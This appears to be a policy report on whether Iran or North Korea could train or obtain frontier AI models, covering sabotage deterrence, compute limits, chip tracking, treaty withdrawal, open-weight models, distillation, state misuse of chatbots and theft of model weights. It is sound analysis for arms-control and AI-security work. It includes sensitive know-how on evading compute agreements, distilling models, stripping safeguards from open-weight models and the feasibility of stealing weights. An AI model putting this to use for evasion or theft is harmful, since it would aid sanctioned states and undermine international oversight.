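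Under this scheme, a government would first spy on a rival's project, then quietly interfere with it, for example by corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, and eventually bomb the site. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted governments to make these steps clear in advance so that nobody mistook sabotage for the start of a general war. They also wanted governments to build data centres away from cities.

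Critics have mostly attacked the comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but nobody can say when an AI project becomes dangerous enough to sabotage, and rivals can't easily see how far it has got. A government might therefore strike too early, or wait until the model is finished and copied. Sabotage may also cause only a short delay if the owner can replace the machines or spread the work over many sites. And a threat to bomb data centres in a nuclear-armed country may be hard to believe, because carrying it out would risk nuclear war.

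The proposal was about the United States, China and Russia, and these objections apply differently to Iran. An agreement with a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP would define a violation, although outsiders might still fail to detect one. Delay would hurt Iran more than China, because Iran would have to smuggle in a replacement for every accelerator it lost. After two bombing campaigns in nine months, Iran's government has little reason to doubt that the threat is serious.

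But Iran's response to the 2026 war disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, raised oil prices around the world and disabled American data centres. A government considering bombing a 4.5-megawatt building in Isfahan would have to weigh the risk of similar retaliation against the benefit of stopping a model no better than many that companies already sell. It might well choose a cyberattack instead. An attack on Iran looks considerably more likely if the site draws 45 megawatts or more and is in plain view, and a treaty is in force.

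### North Korea's protection

North Korea is thought to have about 50 nuclear warheads, along with missiles that can reach the United States and artillery within range of Seoul. Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear sites only in countries that had no nuclear weapons at the time, including Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran. In 1994, before North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon, the Clinton administration considered bombing the Yongbyon reactor and decided against it. An attack would be riskier now, and it is hard to imagine an American president ordering one to stop a training run.

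Covert sabotage would be safer, but North Korea is a difficult target. Around 2010, American agents reportedly tried to infect the country's nuclear programme with a version of Stuxnet, the computer worm that had damaged Iranian centrifuges, and failed because they couldn't reach its isolated network. A training run needs no outside connection once the data and software are on site, so an attacker would face the same obstacle. The hardware is easier to reach before delivery, since every accelerator has to pass through foreign dealers who might sell tampered or faulty chips.

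North Korea could therefore leave a cluster in the open that Iran would have to hide. Satellite images might reveal a 45-megawatt site near Pyongyang within months, but the site might still finish its training run. Other countries are protected by the difficulty of getting 32,000 accelerators and the electricity to run them. If analysts spotted such a site under construction, their governments would probably concentrate on the remaining shipments. Those would have to cross from China or Russia, so Beijing and Moscow would have more say than Washington over whether the site opened.

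## Whether a foreign government or company would train there

A foreign partner would have to bring most of the chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP or more in Iran or North Korea. A company might train there to escape an international limit. China or Russia might want a run that it could deny involvement in. Iran or North Korea might also pay foreigners to train a model for it.

### A company escaping a limit

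Cheap electricity would be a poor reason to train in Iran. Even if the power were free, a company would save only about $14.5 million on a 10^26 FLOP run with Chinese chips. A 0.6 per cent chance of losing the $2.5 billion cluster to seizure or a missile would cancel that saving, and the risk is surely higher than that after the 2026 war.

The nearest precedent is the Chinese bitcoin miners who went to Iran, but they risked far less money. A 60-megawatt mining farm holds about 17,000 machines, worth some $35 million at an assumed $2,000 each, while accelerators using the same power would cost nearly $2 billion. The authorities closed the Rafsanjan farm when electricity ran short, even though it had a licence and Chinese funding.

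North Korea's record with foreign technology companies is worse. The Egyptian company Orascom launched the country's main mobile network in 2008 as majority owner of a joint venture. By 2015 it was reporting that it could not take its profits out of the country and no longer controlled the business.

An AI developer would be easier to rob than Orascom, because its product, a trained model, is a file that the host could copy, and the host's soldiers would guard the building that held it. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of security for AI companies. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company had reached the third, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Security has probably improved since, but no company could keep out a government that controls access to the building and its electricity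 supply.

Staff would also be hard to recruit. In 2022 an American court sentenced Virgil Griffith, who had worked on the cryptocurrency Ethereum, to more than five years in prison for helping North Korea evade sanctions, mainly by speaking at a conference in Pyongyang. An engineer who spent a year building a cluster there could expect legal trouble at least as serious.

Foreign companies that did business with the site from abroad would also be at risk. *Trump's Economic D-Day Threatens Everyone Except China* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Donald Trump threatened "tremendous" consequences for any country whose banks or businesses gave "any type of lifeline to Iran". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent twice declined to say in public whether China would face penalties. A Chinese developer might therefore be treated more leniently than others, but it would risk losing billions of dollars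 if the United States decided to punish it.

The model itself would have to be the reason to train there. If every other developer had stopped at 10^24 FLOP, a company that trained at 10^26 might have something extremely valuable, though it could hardly sell it openly in the countries that had banned it. Belfield calls a state that lets developers escape such a ban a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. Unlike a tax haven, which a company can use without moving its factories, a compute haven has to hold the machines.

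The company would also try other countries first. Iran and North Korea would appeal to it only if nearly every richer and safer state had joined the agreement. It could hide the 40 servers for a 10^24 run more easily in a city where its engineers already lived than in either country.

### China or Russia, for deniability

If China had signed an agreement and wanted to break it, its hardest task would be removing chips from the inspectors' count, which it would have to do wherever it planned to use them. It could then put the chips in its own territory, where inspectors might demand entry, or in a state that admitted no inspectors. Avoiding inspections is the one real advantage such a state offers a foreign patron.

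Deniability is most useful at around 10^25 FLOP, where a cluster might stay hidden and might look like the host's own work. A smaller run might need only a few hundred chips, which would fit in an ordinary building in China, so there would be little reason to move it abroad. A cluster of 32,000 chips in Iran or North Korea would probably show up on satellite images. Since neither state can make accelerators, observers would ask who had supplied them, and Huawei chips would point to China.

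China also has plenty of places to hide chips at home. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), citing Epoch AI, puts China's share of the world's GPU cluster performance in 2025 at about 15 per cent, against roughly three quarters for the United States. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate also implies that China held about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year, and a 10^26 run would need 1.6 per cent of them. By training at home, China would avoid the blockade and the strikes, and no host would end up with a copy of the model.

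The 25-year cooperation agreement that China and Iran signed in 2021 gives little sign of a different plan. The two governments never published the text. In November 2026 Mohammad Bagher Qalibaf, Iran's envoy for China, was still urging them to carry out projects under it and proposing a high-level body to coordinate them (EconoTimes' *Iran Plans High-Level Body to Coordinate Cooperation With China* (2026)). He wanted ties judged by working projects rather than ceremonial agreements, according to PressTV's *Qalibaf* (2026). Iran has probably received little under the agreement if its envoy was still making these appeals five years after the signing.

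More than 300 Iranian and Chinese officials and business people met in Shanghai to promote a $300 billion investment agenda that includes technology, according to PressTV's *Shanghai Forum* (2026). PressTV is Iranian state media, and an agenda does not commit anyone to invest. Chinese companies have sold Iran telecoms equipment and a satellite, but nobody has publicly identified a Chinese AI cluster there.

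Russia has made a more specific promise to North Korea. In Article 10 of the treaty Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un signed in June 2024, the two governments agree to encourage joint research in fields including space, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. The translation in TRANSCEND Media Service's *Full Text of Russia-North Korea Strategic Agreement* (2024) specifies no budget, equipment or timetable for this research, and Article 21 leaves such details to later agreements.

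Two other articles bear on a training site:

- Article 16 commits each side not to join "unilateral" sanctions against the other. UN sanctions are not unilateral, and Russia voted for the 2017 resolution that bans sending computers to North Korea. The treaty therefore gives Russia no legal cover for shipping accelerators, though Russia may not feel that it needs any.
- Article 4 requires immediate military help if either state suffers an armed attack and finds itself at war. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea, Russia Strengthen Military Ties* points out that the help must accord with the UN Charter's article on self-defence. The clause adds a little to the protection that North Korea already gets from its own nuclear weapons.

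Cooperation between Russia and North Korea has grown since then. In October 2026 their education ministers agreed to expand exchanges in AI and opened a Russian-language centre in Pyongyang, as Sokolin (2026) reports in *North Korean, Russian education chiefs agree to boost exchanges in AI*. A month later a joint committee confirmed further cooperation in electric power and trade, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea, Russia hold economic cooperation meeting, agree to boost joint projects* (2026).

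Russia's and North Korea's security services have signed an agreement to protect each other's classified information, up to Russia's highest level of secrecy. *Russia, North Korea signed agreement on protecting classified information* (Bremer, 2026) interprets it as legal groundwork for closer cooperation during the war in Ukraine. A covert AI project would need such a pact, but so would work on missiles, satellites and air defence, which North Korea probably wants more.

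Russia is unlikely to train a model in North Korea in any case, because it is short of accelerators itself. Its fastest publicly listed supercomputer, which the technology company Yandex built in 2021, has about 1,600 Nvidia A100s. They equal some 530 H100s and could perform about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. Russia has probably bought more since, but any chips it sent to Pyongyang would be unavailable to its own companies and army. It also has far more electricity than North Korea and a much larger nuclear arsenal to protect a site at home.

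### Iran or North Korea as the customer

A foreign contractor has a simpler motive, which is to be paid. A. Q. Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to both states.

A South Korean intelligence official described signs in 2024 that North Korea was trying to develop its own generative AI, according to NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*. A programmer who defected after graduating from Kim Chaek University of Technology told NK Insider that the country had the talent but would struggle with international exchange, internet access and high-performance hardware. A contractor abroad could supply all three.

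Buying a cluster for a 10^25 run would cost about $260 million at smugglers' prices. Hiring twenty foreign engineers at $1 million a year each would cost $20 million a year, about 8 per cent of the price of the cluster. Renting chips for the same run would cost about $21 million, at $3 an hour for about 7 million chip-hours. A customer that wanted only the finished model would do better to have the contractor train it in another country and deliver the weights.

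The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns in *Verification of Frontier AI* that developers could evade some hardware-tracking methods by renting computing capacity in other jurisdictions. Renting is the most likely way for a state with money but few chips to get a model trained to its specifications. An agreement would therefore need the cooperation of the government hosting the data centre more than that of Iran or North Korea.

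### Whether an agreement could leave them out

Belfield argues that a handful of governments could make an agreement work. Many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three manufacturers, all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea, whereas each item on the main nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 worldwide. These countries could refuse to sell advanced chips to any state without approved safeguards, and Belfield expects them to keep refusing because a compute haven would undercut their own security, regulation and companies. Advanced chips also become outdated quickly, so a stockpile would not keep a state competitive for long.

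Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) also starts with the states that make advanced chips, including China. They would negotiate an agreement first, then deny high-end hardware to countries that stayed out and offer technical support to those that joined. A halt among the major powers might also make other governments less interested in a rival programme, since they would have less need to keep up.

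Events have weakened parts of Belfield's case. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found chip smuggling to be relatively small, but Epoch AI's median estimate for China alone is now 660,000 H100-equivalents. Belfield also thought China would more likely stay outside the proposed inspection agency. Huawei's chips now fill whole data centres, so an agreement without China would leave out the supplier best placed to sell to Iran and North Korea. Belfield's point that chips become outdated applies only to a race, not to a fixed limit.

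Scher and colleagues take the opposite position in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They write that a halt must cover every country because developers elsewhere would otherwise continue. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a joint American and Chinese halt without global enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years. The next developer to catch up would not be Iranian or North Korean, but the same reasoning eventually applies to those countries because the compute needed for a given level of capability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues use a historical rate of threefold a year, while Patel and Han's small-scale experiments implied 1.9-fold.

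The table applies both rates to a 10^27 FLOP run, roughly today's frontier, and gives the number of H100s that could match that run's result in 90 days.

| Years from now | Falling threefold a year | Falling 1.9-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320,000 | 320,000 |
| 2 | 36,000 | 89,000 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 25,000 |
| 6 | 440 | 6,800 |
| 8 | 50 | 1,900 |
| 10 | 5 | 520 |

On these figures, 320 chips would be enough after six to eleven years. Chip failures would not offset the fall in the number needed. If a tenth of the chips failed each year, a state would lose about 41 per cent of its stock in five years, but even the slower rate would cut the number it needed by 96 per cent. Splitting the chips among several buildings might also work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that better methods of distributed training make it hard to exempt even sites with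 a few hundred chips from monitoring.

The weak point in this argument is its assumption that algorithms would keep improving at the old pace. Most of the improvement comes from laboratories in countries that would probably join the agreement. Scher and colleagues want members to ban research that makes training much cheaper. The ban would also slow Iran and North Korea, since both rely on methods published abroad. Nobody knows how well it would hold, and a leaked technique spreads more easily than AI chips do.

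Scher and colleagues don't think every state has to sign. They expect a coalition led by the United States and China to bring in other potential developers or suppress their work, and much like Belfield, they rely on denying chips to non-members. They disagree with Belfield about how much a few hundred missing chips would matter, and the answer depends on the limit.

### A low limit and a high one

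To enforce a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, chip tracking would have to catch much smaller leaks than it would to enforce a limit on only the largest runs. The table shows how few of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would have to leak to supply a forbidden 90-day run, counting each chip as one H100.

| Limit on training (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach it | Share of the world's frontier chips | What members could do without the two signatures |
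|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.0016% | Make a run costlier and riskier, but not rule it out |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 0.16% | Probably prevent one, if China takes part |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 1.6% | Prevent one, unless a member supplies the chips |

Belfield proposes a registry that would track each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction, and thinks it could begin with reports from only six companies. Scher and colleagues would go further by requiring members to declare every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. These duties fall on members and their companies, so Iran and North Korea would not have to consent.

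Even if only one chip in a thousand were missing from a registry of 20 million, that would be 20,000 chips, enough for about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. That would be tolerable under a 10^27 FLOP limit but far too much under a 10^24 one. Brundage makes a related point that inspectors could keep track of the world's ten largest data centres much more easily than the largest hundred or thousand.

Checks built into the chips could help, for example by reporting the location of smuggled chips. The UN board expects sophisticated versions to take a few years to reach enough of the world's hardware, and some experts it cites doubt they could ever work between rival states. The checks would not affect chips Iran and North Korea already have.

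A high limit also won't stay high, because under Aguirre's design the international agency could lower it to compensate for better algorithms. Holding the permitted capability constant would mean a tenfold cut every two to four years at the rates above, and each cut would require chip tracking to become ten times as precise. With a high limit, an agreement could safely ignore Iran and North Korea at first, but their few hundred chips would become a problem in perhaps six to eleven years. Scher and colleagues start with a low limit, so their draft lets members sabotage or even bomb a non-member's project as a last resort. Iran would have to take that threat seriously, but North Korea might not.

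### What a signature would be worth

North Korea has already signed and left one agreement of this kind. It joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, partly because the Soviet Union wanted it to do so before supplying power reactors. It took more than six years to accept inspections, which the treaty required within 18 months. When inspectors arrived in 1992, their measurements suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In March 1993 it gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it took effect.

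A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's Yongbyon reactor. After the deal broke down, North Korea expelled inspectors in December 2002. On 10 January 2003, it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the required notice period in 1993. The Security Council imposed its first broad sanctions in October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test. The 45 months between the withdrawal announcement and the sanctions would be long enough for 15 training runs of 90 days each.

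North Korea's membership still had some value. Inspectors could take samples, which revealed the undeclared plutonium, and the reactor stood idle for eight years. Inspectors inside the country might also be the only reliable way to detect a 10^24 run, which satellites would probably miss. But membership does not guarantee honesty. Iran ratified the same treaty in 1970 and still began building Natanz in secret. Brundage observes of the later crisis over Iran that even when nobody seriously disputes the inspectors' main findings, they cannot settle what to do about a state that won't follow the rules.

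Scher and colleagues tried to learn from North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state leaving their proposed agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its chip clusters under supervision. North Korea would be unlikely to comply, since it expelled nuclear inspectors before announcing that it was leaving the treaty.

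The bigger danger is that North Korea could join, import a few thousand accelerators for approved uses, and then leave with them, which would put it in a stronger position than if it had never joined. This could happen because Belfield's proposal and that of Scher and colleagues both offer legal access to chips as the main incentive to join. Scher and colleagues suggest safeguards that include hardware locks needing regular approval from other members and placing important equipment in third countries. With North Korea, placing the equipment abroad is safer. It could rent time on monitored chips there in return for admitting inspectors, and if it withdrew again, it would lose access and keep no hardware.

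## What both states can do with open or stolen models

Chip embargoes and treaties do little to keep a trained model out of either country. Anyone with an internet connection can download an open-weight model, and Iran probably already owns enough accelerators to run one of the best. The same few machines could run a stolen model.

### The hardware a finished model needs

Memory sets the minimum, because the accelerators have to hold all the weights at once. For a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each,

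10^12 weights × 1 byte = 1,000 GB, and 1,000 GB ÷ 80 GB per H100 = 12.5 accelerators.

The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, so an operator would use 16 H100s in two servers. At the Horinger rate they would draw about 34 kilowatts, less than the average illegal bitcoin site in Iran. They would cost about $1.3 million at smugglers' prices.

Several leading open-weight models of 2026 are about this size or larger. The investor Tunguz (2026) lists Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, at 975 billion weights, and Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot, at 2.8 trillion. Running Kimi K3 would take five servers with eight H100s each, or three if the operator compressed each weight to half a byte and accepted slightly worse answers.

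Iran's few hundred H100-equivalents would be enough for any of these if they include a few dozen data-centre chips with large memories. North Korea's known hardware is poorly suited to them. A gaming card like the RTX 2070 has eight gigabytes of memory, so a trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight would fill 125 cards, and the slow links between them would make it nearly useless. But Google and Alibaba also publish much smaller models. One with 8 billion weights needs four gigabytes at half a byte per weight, so it runs on a single card.

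Adapting a model also takes little compute. Fine-tuning a trillion-weight model on 100 million word-pieces, roughly the text of 750 English books, would take at most 6 × 10^20 FLOP by the rule of six FLOP per weight per word-piece. The real figure is usually lower, because many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each word-piece. Fine-tuning needs more memory than running the model, but a team can avoid this by adding a small set of new weights and training only those.

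The table gives the time each job would take on the same 16 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Job | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting a 7-billion-weight model to Persian, as the University of Tehran did | 8 × 10^19 | 3.5 hours |
| Fine-tuning a trillion-weight model on 100 million word-pieces | Up to 6 × 10^20 | About a day |
| Training from scratch at the lowest threshold | 10^24 | 5 years |
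| Training from scratch at the late-2026 frontier | 10^27 | 5,000 years |

Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a stronger model's answers, takes about as much compute as fine-tuning. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Assuming 1,000 tokens per exchange, that is 16 billion tokens, and training an 8-billion-parameter model on all of them would take 33 hours on 16 H100s.

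A state that wanted to avoid an American company's attention could train a smaller model on answers from an open-weight model. If 16 accelerators generated 5,000 tokens a second, a fairly cautious assumption, they would produce 16 billion in about five weeks. The smaller model would be weaker than the open-weight one, especially on subjects that the answers it was trained on didn't cover, but it would run on a gaming graphics card.

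### How far open-weight models trail

A state that only downloads models stays some months behind the best ones. Epoch AI (2026) finds that since January 2026 the top open-weight models have trailed the top closed ones by four months on average, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The gap is 8 points, similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated the gap at three months and 7 points, and the change since then is too small to call a trend.

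Other estimates are longer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own paper estimated a gap of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Neither figure is reliable to the month, since each depends on the choice of benchmarks, and developers can tune a model for public tests.

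North Korea is probably most interested in the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, leads the open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities. It trails the closed frontier by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest closed models.

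A team in Tehran or Pyongyang that downloads the best available model in December 2026 gets one about as capable as the best closed models were between April and August. The team relies on a few companies, most of them Chinese, to keep publishing their models. CAISI (2026) judged in July that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the world's most capable open-weight model at its release. If Z.ai and its rivals stopped publishing, both states would keep the models they had already downloaded but would get no better ones.

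### Fountain of Wisdom

North Korea showed its first known chatbot, "Fountain of Wisdom", at an IT exhibition in Pyongyang in October 2026, and an educational television channel featured it on 17 November. The chatbot translates and answers questions about science and technology in Korean or English. 38 North studied the footage and credits the work to Kim Il Sung University's AI institute and a Pyongyang software company, Phurunhanul Trading, according to Dunya News' *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

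A separate program appears to screen each question before the model receives it. Users also see a warning, which *North Korea Deploys Its Own AI Chatbot* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes in 38 North's translation: "Do not ask questions with socio-political content or uncultured questions." Kim Min-jung of INSS, a South Korean think tank, told Radio Free Asia that the government wants to satisfy people's curiosity through a channel it controls before they turn to foreign media (*North Korea unveils AI chatbot, but puts ideological control before innovation*, 2026).

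38 North thinks the underlying model is more likely an open-weight one from an American or Chinese laboratory, such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, than one built entirely by North Koreans. *North Korea shows off 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* (Morales, 2026) quotes North Korea's description, "development of our style generative AI model", which would fit an adapted foreign model as well as a domestic one.

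The main argument that the North Korean model was built from an open-weight one is that this takes less computing power. Kim notes that a team with the files needs only some extra training in its own language, which a few older chips can handle. A model that North Koreans had trained from scratch on their own text would also have difficulty answering well in two languages. But 38 North and Kim are relying on television footage and published papers, and neither has examined the model.

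In June 2026 researchers at North Korea's State Academy of Sciences described a scaled-down version of GPT-2, an OpenAI design from 2019, which they had trained on Korean text for a handwriting-recognition system. This shows that the academy can train a small language model itself but, as Kim notes, not that the researchers used OpenAI's weights or that the chatbot has foreign origins.

Fountain of Wisdom could be a small model trained domestically. Training a model with a billion weights on 100 billion tokens would take 6 × 10^20 FLOP, which 16 RTX 2070 cards could supply in about ten weeks. Such a model would make frequent mistakes, but state television probably wouldn't show them. Fountain of Wisdom is more likely to be built on foreign weights, with a probability of perhaps four in five. A few hours of outside testing would probably settle the question, because a fine-tuned model usually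 keeps many of the original's quirks and errors.

North Korea has not disclosed the chatbot's hardware, training data or number of users. 38 North thinks the country's lack of large data centres could make it harder to deploy the most advanced models. Even if North Korea built the chatbot entirely itself, that would not be evidence that it can train a model near 10^24 FLOP, since a billion-weight model takes less than a thousandth of that.

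### Hackers, forgers and false job applicants

Both states also use American chatbots, and the companies that run them can see some of this use. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts belonging to five state-linked hacking groups, including one from Iran and one from North Korea. The groups had used the models for research, coding and drafting messages to their targets.

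In January 2025 Google reported that Iranian groups were the heaviest government-backed users of its Gemini model. More than ten Iranian groups used it, and Iranians accounted for about three quarters of the use that Google linked to influence campaigns. Google concluded that the tools helped such groups work faster and produce more but did not give them new abilities.

Anthropic's August 2025 misuse report described North Korean workers who relied on Claude to win and keep remote jobs at large American companies. Some could not write basic code or professional English without it. The model had replaced years of training for them, a greater effect than Google found.

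OpenAI has also banned accounts from North Korea. Soon after one such ban, a North Korean propaganda outlet released a video of scholars in the country learning about ChatGPT (Jung 2025, *North Korea shows signs of ramping up ChatGPT use*). South Korean intelligence had already reported in 2024 that North Korean hackers were using generative AI to find targets (NK Insider). In the most expensive suspected case, the Binance theft, the hackers are believed to have had help from AI, though it isn't clear how much the AI contributed (Harrison Dupré, citing Bloomberg).

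The companies' reports cover only the accounts the companies caught, which leaves out anyone running an open-weight model on their own computers. Nobody can switch off a downloaded model the way a company can ban an account. Semafor notes that users can also remove the safeguards that make such a model refuse dangerous requests. As open-weight models improve, the companies will probably see less of what either state does with AI.

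Sanctions evasion is another use. *Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold 2026), a paper for the think tank RUSI, distinguishes evasion in which AI helps with single tasks from evasion in which AI runs the whole scheme. Arnold, who served on the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea, thinks AI has not changed the basic methods so far. Forgery, front companies and indirect payments are decades old, and AI makes them faster and cheaper.

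The evidence of AI use in sanctions evasion is much better for North Korea than for Iran. North Korean IT workers have used AI to write job applications, invent online identities and disguise their faces in live video interviews. Arnold also names Iran among the states that use AI to evade sanctions. But the Iranian cases in the paper's history of the subject involve mislabelled goods and a maker of drone navigation parts that took payment in stablecoins, and none of them required AI. The US State Department paid for the research, and it has an interest in treating the two states as one problem.

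All of this takes very little computing power. An ordinary commercial account or one small open-weight model is enough to write a cover letter or a false invoice, so tighter controls on accelerators would hardly affect these uses.

### The satellite model

Chang Guang Satellite Technology trained its image model on only 16 Nvidia A800s, according to the company's own paper, *CGEarthEye* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). That was enough because the model was small and training ran for 150 days. The five versions have between 22 million and 1.1 billion weights, far fewer than a modern language model has.

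The model learned from 15 million unlabelled satellite images. During training, it learned to recognise that cropped, recoloured or partly hidden versions of an image showed the same place. For locations in China, it also compared images from different seasons. A user can then train a small extra part for a particular task, such as finding objects or spotting changes between two dates. Yi and colleagues tested the model on ten public benchmarks and report better scores than earlier models of this kind.

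Sixteen A800s running for 150 days at 40 per cent utilisation perform about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, under 3 per cent of the lowest threshold. Simorgh, the Iranian supercomputer from 2021, could do as much in less than four weeks if its claimed speed is right. Iran would find it much harder to match the images, which have a resolution of 0.75 metres and come from Chang Guang's Jilin-1 satellites. The company describes these satellites as the world's largest commercial constellation of their kind.

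Iran might not need to repeat the training, because the paper promises public release of the finished weights. Iran may not need its own model either. IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops* reports that three Chinese companies used AI to locate American fighter jets, fuel depots and radar sites and put the results on open platforms. The US State Department sanctioned those companies and a fourth entity on 8 May 2026.

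How much any of this helped Iran's missiles is less clear. Stephen (2026) reports in *American chips, Iranian strikes* that CNBC could not establish whether Chang Guang's model had analysed the images behind particular strikes. China's foreign ministry denied the original account of the satellite sale. Stephen places the satellite Iran bought in Chang Guang's network, but Chase Tactical's *Iran Used Chinese Spy Satellite to Target U.S. Bases*, relaying the Financial Times, says a company called Earth Eye developed and launched it.

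Kasapoglu, of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argues that Iran's hits on radar sites and aircraft looked lucky at first but probably drew on foreign satellite data. That is plausible, but satellite data is useful even without AI, since an analyst can find an air base in a good photograph. AI is more useful for searching thousands of images for things that move, such as aircraft and mobile radars. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that American officials and experts disagree about whether the tools the Chinese firms advertise are a real threat.

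The case shows that a model with military uses can cost very little to train, but it is weaker evidence that this model made Iranian strikes more accurate.

### Stealing the weights

Stealing the weights of a leading model would give either state a better model than it could download. Training that model required billions of dollars' worth of hardware, but its weights fit on a hard drive. Copying them leaves the original in place, so the owner might never notice.

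RAND's 2024 study of how to protect weights introduced the five security levels and described the attackers each should stop. The fourth level should withstand a routine operation by a capable state, which RAND pictured as about 100 specialists working for a year with up to $10 million. The fifth should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, and RAND thought companies would need years of work and government help to reach that level.

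North Korea could easily afford the fourth-level operation, since ten million dollars is about half a per cent of the bitcoin and ether it still held from the Binance theft. Its hackers have also repeatedly broken into companies that guard large sums of money. Iran's hacking groups are less known for theft, but they are numerous and experienced.

The companies' own security ratings are only partly reassuring. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced stricter security designed to stop criminal groups, most insiders and broad, untargeted campaigns by states, but said the standard did not cover the most sophisticated state attackers. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels to set higher security targets for more dangerous models, but a target doesn't show what a company has achieved. Both the companies' protection and the attackers' AI tools have probably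 improved since 2025.

Both states have already stolen at least as much data as a trillion-weight model contains. South Korean police said in 2024 that North Korean hackers had taken 1,014 gigabytes, about the size of such a model, from a court computer network over about two years. Police could identify the contents of less than 1 per cent of it. American prosecutors charged nine Iranians in 2018 with stealing more than 31 terabytes from universities and other organisations, partly for the Revolutionary Guards. But courts and universities are easier to steal from than an AI laboratory, which can limit how much data leaves its network and flag unusual transfers.

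By the end of 2025, no company or government had publicly accused Iran or North Korea of stealing a leading model's weights. This is weak evidence that neither had done so, since a theft might go undetected for a long time. The South Korean court intrusion lasted two years. The best-known leaks involved people who already had access. Meta's first LLaMA model spread online in 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In 2024, the French company Mistral said that a customer's employee had leaked an early model.

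North Korea also has a reason not to steal model weights. Its best hackers stole more than $6 billion in one evening, and time spent breaking into an AI laboratory would take them away from cryptocurrency exchanges. They would gain a model perhaps four to eight months ahead of one they could download for free. A government that wanted a particular ability, such as finding unknown software flaws, might still think that lead worth having, and it would be worth more if the laboratory had a stronger model that it had not released.

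### Whether theft amounts to hosting

A state that steals a model gets the same file it would have produced by hosting the training run. Hosting a 10^27 FLOP run takes 320,000 H100-equivalents and about $26 billion at smugglers' prices. Running the model takes 16 accelerators and about $1.3 million, roughly 20,000 times less. If other governments mainly fear that Iran or North Korea will have a model that can find software flaws or help design weapons, theft is as bad as hosting. It is also far more likely.

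However, 16 accelerators can run only one copy of the model. At the table's assumed rates of 5,000 word-pieces a second for the whole copy and 50 for each AI agent, that copy supports 100 agents at once.

| Accelerators | Copies of a trillion-weight model | Agents at once |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 100 |
| 320, enough for a 10^24 run | 20 | 2,000 |
| 2,000, the top of Iran's likely range | 125 | 12,500 |
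| 1.2 million, Colossus 2 | 75,000 | 7.5 million |

A hundred agents working day and night could significantly help a hacking unit or a weapons laboratory. Two thousand would be about as many as the IT workers North Korea is believed to have abroad. But neither number would transform a national economy or match the number an American company can use for research. The chip embargo still limits uses that depend on scale, even after a state has the weights.

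A state that steals a model's weights also does not get the training data, methods or experience needed to make the next model. A strong stolen model could help with some of this by writing code and producing training examples, but the state would still lack the chips for a large run. A state that had hosted the original run would have a working cluster and could train again.

At the current pace of AI development, a freely downloadable model would match a stolen copy of the best released model within about four to eight months, so the thief would have to keep stealing to stay ahead of open models. If an agreement stopped large training runs, a model stolen just before the halt could remain among the best in the world for years, because nobody would release anything better. Inspectors could not be sure of deleting every copy.

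Running it would also be hard to detect. A trillion-weight model fits on 16 H100-equivalents, and the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would make members declare a cluster only if it is larger than that.
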